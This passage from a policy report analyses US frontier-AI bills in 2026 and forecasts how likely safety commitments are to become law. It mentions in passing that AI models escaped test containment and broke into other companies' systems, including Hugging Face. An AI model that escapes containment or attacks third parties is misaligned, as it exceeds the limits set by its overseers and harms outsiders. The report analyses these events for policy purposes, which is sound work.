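That threshold is a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The summer's break-ins caused nothing close to that, so Commerce would have needed evidence of a much greater danger to halt the models. But the companies would probably have had to report the break-ins, because the bill treats loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The state laws count loss of control only if it causes a death or injury.

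The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors had also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, and calls this sensible after the week's news. New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours, so the sponsors could have copied them even if no incident had occurred.

The break-in gave the sponsors a new argument. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited it when the bill came out, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and in August the sponsors urged Congress to act "before the next major incident". But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

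### Two drafts that would have overridden the states

More powerful people were behind the next proposal. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

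On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The draft would also override state AI laws. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not include the bill among the three serious frontier AI bills then under consideration.

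The majority leader's involvement suggests that the subject had risen on the Senate's agenda, and the incidents may well have helped. But they did not give it priority over everything else. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies and their models, but the evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), payment could not depend on the result. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) cites Bullock's objection that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least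 troublesome audit. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could also choose their own auditors, and certification under that programme had no detectable effect on accidents.

To block a model under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the company, its users and the public, but the bill does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

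Hashim prefers Anthropic's bill to the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment. He thinks the bill's main purpose is to protect Anthropic from a government that had already restricted one of the company's models. If so, Anthropic had the same kind of motive as Britain's embryo researchers, who accepted licensing partly because they feared a ban. After safety advocates criticized the bill, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said its preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

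### Tougher bills after the midterms

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a draft in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, who had co-sponsored the water security bill in August, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

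| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Power to block a model | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors; licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Commerce, through temporary emergency orders | Overrides them |
| Senate draft, September | Not settled | Government, subject to a court challenge | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Overrides them |
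| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Independent evaluators | Government | Leaves room for stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce | Leaves room for stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent evaluators | No release without approval | Leaves room for stronger ones |

The SAFE AI Act most closely matches the summer's incidents. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used the liability rule against OpenAI. The MONITOR Act would control release most strictly, by requiring a licence for each advanced model, but that would not by itself stop a model from escaping during an earlier test.

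Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These powers are meant to address the concern that AI systems will soon build their successors faster than people can check them, and have little to do with the break-ins.

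The bills' start dates differ as much as their duties. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately but given the new regulator 180 days to write its three main sets of rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop, and that neither the states nor the federal government would check much in the meantime. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would begin 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in June 2027, those duties would start in December 2028, almost a year after the Illinois audits.

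### How much of this the incidents caused

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest case for the incidents' influence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". Beyer cites recent incidents and expert warnings as reasons for urgency. But sponsors naturally mention the latest scandal, and neither says the incidents changed their mind. Trahan remains the clearest known example of a legislator who changed her mind, and she did so because of Mythos.

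Most of the bills' contents also predate the summer. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed mandatory government testing in 2025. Bullock reports that administration officials were considering compulsory licences for frontier models, similar to the approval of new medicines, before OpenAI's disclosure. The requirements for outside audits, incident reports and published safety frameworks came from state laws and earlier drafts. The limits on the pace of development are the main exception. This fits the timing claim, though Congress has not yet passed a law whose timing we could explain.

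The change on preemption is the hardest to attribute. In June the two sponsors wanted to suspend a broad range of state laws for three years. Their July bill covered fewer subjects but had no end date, and by December all three leading bills preserved stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents made state protections harder to attack, but so did the Democrats' election victory, and the sponsors had started to narrow the preemption clause before July.

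The shift may also reflect who is writing the bills more than what Congress would accept. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill seems to have lost its most important Republican sponsor by dropping preemption. The one Republican on the SAFE AI Act, Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. A series of break-ins has not settled the dispute over preemption, which blocked a federal breach notification law for two decades.

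### The case against binding rules

In his December 2025 order, President Trump argued that American companies need freedom from burdensome regulation to win a global race in AI, and that 50 different sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups. He asked for a single, minimally burdensome national standard to replace conflicting state rules. The three leading bills of December would add federal duties without removing the state ones, which from his point of view is close to the worst combination. His choices in 2026 are consistent with this position. The reviews, the framework and the pact all relied on companies' agreement, and only the export controls did not.

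The argument about start-ups is weaker against these bills, because the original FRONTIER Act reserves audits for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the state laws exempt smaller developers from most duties. The argument about international competition is stronger, because a pause or a delayed release slows a company down whether or not its foreign rivals accept the same limits.

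In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

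Sacks' suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some proposals better than others. The waiting period would slow the leading companies most, which makes it an unlikely way to protect them. The suspicion fits Anthropic's leaked bill better, because the bill would replace state laws with a federal system under which the company could pay its own evaluators and the government could hardly ever block a model. Safety advocates attacked the bill for much the same reason, though they wanted stricter rules and Sacks wants fewer.

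Another objection is practical, and some supporters of regulation share it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint depended on evaluation methods and types of reports that do not exist yet. If Congress required audits before anyone knew how to do them well, companies could satisfy the law with paperwork, as critics said happened under the early cybersecurity standards for the power grid. Bullock replies that the government needs years to build expertise and should therefore start before a crisis. Both points can be true, and together they favour a law that gives a regulator the power to write detailed standards later, which Anthropic's draft would not grant.

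The Hugging Face attack supports a further argument for caution. The company's defenders first turned to a leading American model, but its safeguards against hacking kept it from helping, so they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires broad access to AI for everyone who defends a network. Rules that only made the best models harder to use could leave victims worse off. That is a good reason to give defenders special access, as OpenAI then did for Hugging Face, but a weak reason to leave companies' internal tests unregulated, since better containment would have prevented the attack.

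### Case records

| Field | Government review before release | Federal law on frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Testing agreements, August 2024; reviews under the order of 2 June 2026 | White House and Seoul commitments; pact of 29 September 2026 |
| Ready proposal | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, autumn 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026; the state laws |
| Incident | Mythos, April 2026, warning without harm | Break-ins by OpenAI's models, disclosed 21 July 2026, then by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's; close match for rules on internal testing, weak for rules on release |
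| Law | None; export controls on one model, 12 June 2026 | None; at least three serious bills in December 2026 |
| Entry into force | None; voluntary framework finished by 3 August 2026 | None; voluntary deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Verdict | Still voluntary; a warning probably prompted the order | Still voluntary; the two-year period after the first disclosure ends in July 2028 |

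## Which AI commitments are likely to become law, and when

The record of older safety commitments gives a rough yearly rate at which they become law. A forecaster can adjust that rate for the features of each AI commitment and use it to estimate the chance that the commitment becomes law by a given date.

A forecast also needs a test that anyone can apply when its date arrives. A commitment counts as law here once a statute or an agency rule puts a duty on frontier AI companies in general and sets a penalty for breach. The date of passage counts, even if the duty starts later. Requests for cooperation don't count, and neither do export controls on one company's model. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a crowd forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, used a similar test that excluded executive orders, research funding and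 general privacy or cybersecurity laws.

### Turning a yearly rate into a chance

If laws arrive at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of getting one within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

The rate depends on whether an incident worse than the break-ins of 2026 happens. If, for illustration, the rate is 0.10 a year without a worse incident and 0.35 with one, the chance of a law within two years is 18 percent or 50 percent, respectively. If a worse incident is 40 percent likely, the combined chance is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 50, or about 31 percent.

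In the earlier cases, promises made since 1985 became law at a rate of 0.05 a year when there had been no recent incident. The rate for all promises was 0.28 a year in the two years after an incident. These rates give a lower estimate.

| Yearly rates | Two years, no graver incident | Two years, graver incident | Combined, if such an incident is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 0.10 and 0.35 | 18% | 50% | 31% |
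| From the count: 0.05 and 0.28 | 10% | 43% | 23% |

Commitments made since 1985 became law at a rate of 0.42 after an incident, but that is probably too high, because historians tend to forget incidents that changed nothing. The older cases lower the estimate to a more cautious 0.28.

A "graver incident" is one that meets the count's strict definition and that the public blames on a frontier AI model. It must kill or badly hurt at least 20 people, or cut off an essential service to a million. No incident of that size has been publicly traced to a frontier model in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Two common rules of thumb for estimating the rate of something that has not happened yet divide either half an event or one event by the time observed, which gives 0.125 or 0.25 a year. A rate between them, 0.17 a year, implies a 17 percent chance of a graver incident by the end of 2027, 30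 percent by the end of 2028 and 50 percent by the end of 2030. These figures may be too low, because models are much more capable now than they were for most of those four years.

The incident could come at any point before the deadline, and one in the last month would leave no time to pass a law. The forecasts below therefore assume it comes halfway through the period.

### Adjusting for five features

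Five features help distinguish commitments that an average rate groups together, such as a duty to publish a document and a duty to stop research.

| Feature | What earlier cases suggest | Effect on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already law somewhere | Other states copied California's breach law, though Congress did not | × 1.25 |
| Cheap for the leading companies | Few carmakers had reason to fight a braking law once most new cars had the equipment | × 1.25 |
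| An outsider can check it | Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research was easy to verify | × 1.25 |
| Ready proposal | Eight of the ten laws that followed an incident or public shock had one | × 1.25, but only without a graver incident |
| Matches a recent incident | Pipeline rules came 20 days after the Colonial attack | Start from 0.10 or 0.14 instead of 0.05 |

Each of the first four features divides the rate by 1.25 if it is missing and leaves the rate unchanged if it is partly present. A commitment with all four has about 2.4 times the usual rate, and one with none has about 0.4 times. The factor of 1.25 is a judgement. Each feature gets the same modest weight because fifteen promises are too few to show how much each one matters. A ready proposal does not raise the rate further after a graver incident, because most of the laws behind the 0.28 figure already had such a proposal.

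The fifth feature gets more weight because the count measured it directly. But most incidents in the count were large, while the break-ins of 2026 hurt nobody, so a commitment that closely matches the break-ins starts from 0.14, half the full rate after an incident. One that partly matches them starts from 0.10. Both rates return to 0.05 in July 2028, two years after the first disclosure.

Some evidence suggests that the break-ins changed what legislators want. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. He also pressed for a committee session on the bill in September.

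President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029, so the forecasts halve the federal rate until then.

### A worked example: outside audits under federal law

By the end of 2028, about 2.1 years from now, will a federal law require frontier AI companies to have an outsider audit their safety practices?

Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits from 2028. A legal duty would require little extra from the leading companies, six of which have promised the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, also proposes detailed audit rules. A company and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own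 framework, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Outsiders can only partly check whether a company meets such a duty. They can see whether it has published an audit report, but it is much harder to see whether the auditor looked carefully. The duty also only partly addresses the break-ins. An auditor might have noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet, but the audit would mainly compare the company's conduct with its own plan.

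The calculation is then:

- Rate without a graver incident: 0.10 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 0.195, halved for the veto to 0.098. After July 2028, when the break-ins stop counting as recent, it falls to 0.049.
- Chance without a graver incident: 1.6 years at 0.098 and 0.5 at 0.049 give 1 − *e*^(−0.181), or about 16.6 percent.
- Rate after a graver incident: 0.28 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 0.44, halved to 0.22.
- Chance with a graver incident halfway through: 1.05 years at 0.098 and 1.05 at 0.22, or about 28.4 percent.
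- Combined, with a 30 percent chance of a graver incident: 0.7 × 16.6 + 0.3 × 28.4, or about 20 percent.

Halving all the rates would lower the answer to 11 percent, and doubling them would raise it to 36 percent. Either is possible because the rates are based on so few cases.

In this example, a graver incident raises the chance of an audit law by only about 12 percentage points, because lawmakers would have little more than a year to respond and the same president could still veto the bill. The effect is much larger over a longer period. By the end of 2030, the chance is about 65 percent with a graver incident and 31 percent without one.

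### The forecasts

The same five questions give different answers for the other commitments.

| Commitment | Already law somewhere | Cheap | Checkable | Ready proposal | Matches the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Closely |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
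| Secure model weights under the company's own plan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Government testing before release | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government power to block a release | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on automated AI research | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The next table contains this report's own forecasts, rounded to the nearest 5 percent except for the smallest. The second-to-last column covers any US state or the European Union. Where it has three figures, they are for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

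| Commitment | Federal law by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | State or EU law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 15% | 25% | 55% | Already law | The leading companies already publish them, and three states supply the text |
| Incident reporting | 15% | 25% | 50% | Already law | It fits the break-ins best and costs little |
| Outside audits | 10% | 20% | 50% | Passed in Illinois; 85% in force by end of 2028 | Companies have promised auditors, but few people know how to do the work |
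| Weight security | 10% | 25% | 50% | Already law | Bills on safety frameworks usually include it |
| Government testing before release | 5% | 10% | 30% | 2%, 5%, 15% | Voluntary testing works well enough to weaken the case for a duty |
| Power to block a release | 5% | 15% | 40% | Already law in the EU | Most serious bills include it, but a delayed release is expensive |
| Limits on automated AI research | 2% | 5% | 20% | 1%, 3%, 10% | It would slow the leading companies and is hard to check from outside |

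The rows depend on each other because one bill can impose several duties. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover frameworks, incident reports, audits, weight security and blocking orders. The chance that Congress passes at least one of the seven duties by the end of 2028 is therefore about 30 percent, far less than the sum of the column.

This bundling is also why two estimates in the table are higher than the formula's. Taken alone, weight security has a 12 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2028 under the formula, but the table gives it 25 percent because any law on safety frameworks would almost certainly include it. A requirement to meet a fixed minimum standard for weight security is perhaps half as likely as a requirement that companies follow their own plans. The formula also gives 12 percent for the power to block a release, which the table raises to 15 percent.

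Frameworks score highest partly because the largest companies want a federal version. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". For incident reporting, outsiders have difficulty detecting a hidden break-in, but victims can disclose it, as Hugging Face did. Representative Erin Houchin called that attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office.

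Government testing is less likely to become law, partly because more companies have agreed to it voluntarily. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to government tests before release. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which powerful models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June was voluntary.

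The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous frontier model. A duty to build a shutdown switch into the model looks much less likely to spread. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed such a duty, but CSIS found none in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

More states may require audits before Congress does. A Michigan bill would require them but was not close to passing in June 2026, and a Massachusetts bill would only make companies disclose whether they had used an outside assessor. There is perhaps a 45 percent chance that a second state passes an audit requirement by the end of 2028, since California and New York both considered one and dropped it.

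### What markets and other forecasters expected

Prediction markets and forecasting sites offer a check on these numbers, but the available figures are from July 2026 or earlier, before most of the break-ins and the Democrats' election victory.

The most useful forecasts come from Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions. Its page on compulsory outside evaluation of AI systems lists several related questions and the forecast for each as of June 2026.

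| Metaculus question | Forecast | Forecasters | Nearest forecast in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety checks mandatory before 20 January 2029 | 35% | 167 | Frameworks by end of 2028: 25% |
| US government veto over deployment by 2028 | 30% | 99 | Power to block by end of 2028: 15% |
| Evaluation by accredited bodies mandatory before 2035 | 45% | 34 | Audits by end of 2030: 50% |
| US government list of AI safety incidents by 2030 | 33% | 53 | Incident reporting by end of 2030: 50% |
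| Cybersecurity law for powerful AI by 2030 | 85% | 59 | Weight security by end of 2030: 50% |

The first question is the closest comparison, but it also counts regulations and executive orders, which explains much of the gap. The forecast was already rising before the break-ins. A page by the Metaculus user sandman showed it at 25 percent in October 2025.

The accredited evaluations in the third question are stricter than the audits in the forecast table, because an evaluator would have to examine the AI system's potential to cause a global catastrophe, while an auditor could review just the company's paperwork. People on Metaculus would presumably have given a higher figure for audits. Similarly, companies could report incidents to an agency without the government maintaining a list of them, so the lower Metaculus figure for a list is consistent with 50 percent for reporting.

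The disagreement over cybersecurity is real. An earlier version of the question, will_aldred and Lawrence's *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, stood at 83 percent in 2024 with 44 forecasters. They may have expected a narrow clause in a defence bill to count. Even so, 85 percent looks too high, because Congress has failed for two decades to pass a general breach notification law and still has not set a minimum cybersecurity standard for water utilities.

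Short-term markets are less informative. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that the betting site Polymarket put the chance at 30 percent on 18 May 2026. By 30 May it had fallen to 13 percent, according to Miller's (2026) *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. Total trading had grown from about $98,000 to about $99,000, so perhaps a thousand dollars' worth of bets cut the price by more than half. The market's rules were also so broad that a law restricting how AI systems interact with customers would have counted as an AI safety bill.

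Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew 820 forecasters and stood at a 21 percent probability in July. A Manifold market on the same question stood at 26 percent in May. Either a law or an executive order would count if it imposed at least one new safety requirement on a private AI company. A new statute in 2026 is now very unlikely, because less than four weeks of the year remain and no bill is close to a final vote.

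RAND's forecasters gave a final 1 percent chance of binding federal legislation before 2026, and no such law passed, but one correct forecast about a quiet year is little evidence that they can predict a sudden change. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* also gives a 20 percent chance, as of December 2025, that the US or Britain will offer tax incentives before 2029 to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Incentives are usually easier to pass than requirements, so a 20 percent chance of compulsory federal audits looks slightly high by comparison, although companies had not yet promised to hire auditors when RAND's forecasters answered.

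### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. All unpassed bills, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

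The new majority makes a committee vote more likely. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cites Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what his party is doing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

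A bill would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies. If he believes that, he has little reason to sign a law that would make him follow a procedure before using that power.

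A veto is not certain, though. The president's administration has already obtained promises of outside audits and blocked foreign access to one company's model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, says his testing bill would "firm up" what the administration already does informally. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, suggested that the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Republicans can make both arguments for turning voluntary commitments into law without criticising the president.

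The most plausible deal before 2029 would combine federal duties with some preemption of state law. Trump has asked for a single national standard, and the largest companies want one too. The Democrats' newer bills leave room for stronger state laws, which makes them easier to pass in the House but makes Trump less likely to sign them. The election therefore improves the chances of a vote more than the chances of a law, and the forecasts still halve the probabilities to account for a possible veto.

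Even if a federal law passed quickly, its requirements would take time to apply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For federal audits to be in force by the end of 2028, a law like that would have to pass by the end of 2027, and the chance of it passing by then is about 10 percent. Most duties in the SAFE AI Act would take even longer to start.

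### How the forecasts could go wrong

A federal law could leave companies with fewer duties for a while. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill's preemption clause is aimed at closely related laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If the clause took effect on 1 July 2027, California's duty to follow a published framework would end at once, and the federal one would begin up to a year later. The Illinois audits due in January 2028 would never start. Forecasts that the bill would pass would be correct, even though companies would have fewer duties than before for most of that year.

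Court challenges could have a similar effect without any action by Congress. The president's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS. Companies could also sue, arguing, for instance, that a duty to publish safety information violates their freedom of speech. The 85 percent estimate for Illinois allows for both court challenges and preemption. The risk of a lawsuit is greater for more demanding laws, because companies have less reason to sue over rules they helped write.

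Some laws have little practical effect. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the largest companies would have to hire a licensed evaluator starting one year after the government licenses the first evaluator with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so the duty could never begin if officials don't issue one.

The bill also gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the job. The bill's registration fees would pay only for the register of companies. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations, which would make it easier for a company to comply only on paper.

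The regulator's independence could also be a problem. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been sending informal reports to the White House. A law that made the centre's tests compulsory would be less effective if political officials could influence the results.

Finally, the next serious incident might involve a foreign model or an open one, whose weights anyone can download. American audits would not have prevented a disaster caused by a Chinese open model, and companies would say so. Congress might instead restrict foreign models or the publication of weights. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of open-source AI regulation by 2028 at 33 percent. If a third of graver incidents were of this kind and did not make an audit law more likely, the chance of a federal audit law by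 the end of 2030 would fall from about 48 percent to 43 percent.

### Signs to watch

The table shows how far a forecaster should move the 20 percent estimate for federal audits by the end of 2028 if each event happens or doesn't. The chances of each event and the new estimates are judgements, but they have to be consistent, so the two new estimates in each row, weighted by the chance of each outcome, average to about 20 percent. If they averaged to 30 percent, the current estimate would be too low.

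| By | Event | Chance | Audit estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six companies in the White House pact have hired an outside auditor | 70% | 21% | 18% |
| 30 June 2027 | A congressional committee approves a bill that requires outside audits | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| 31 December 2027 | The House or Senate passes such a bill | 25% | 60% | 7% |
| 31 December 2027 | The president says he would sign a binding AI safety law | 15% | 60% | 13% |
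| 31 December 2027 | A graver incident occurs | 17% | 32% | 18% |
| 1 January 2028 | The Illinois audits begin without a court order against them | 85% | 21% | 14% |

A forecaster can't add these changes together because the events aren't independent. For example, a president's promise to sign a bill makes a vote in both chambers more likely.

The first deadline will attract attention but should barely change the forecast, because the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan notes. If all six signatories hire an auditor, they will show that audits are affordable, but opponents could then argue that a law is unnecessary. The other dates in the pact, on 31 January 2027, should change the forecast by a point at most.

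From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of the serious AI incidents that companies report. A high total would make a federal reporting duty more likely, perhaps by three percentage points. A total of zero would be harder to interpret, because the law's definition leaves out most security breaches that injure nobody.

If there is no graver incident and no federal law by the end of July 2028, the break-ins no longer count as recent, and the yearly rate for audits falls by half. The next president takes office in January 2029. If that president supports binding rules, a forecaster should remove the halving for the veto. If the president opposes them, the forecaster should keep that halving and lower the 2030 figures.
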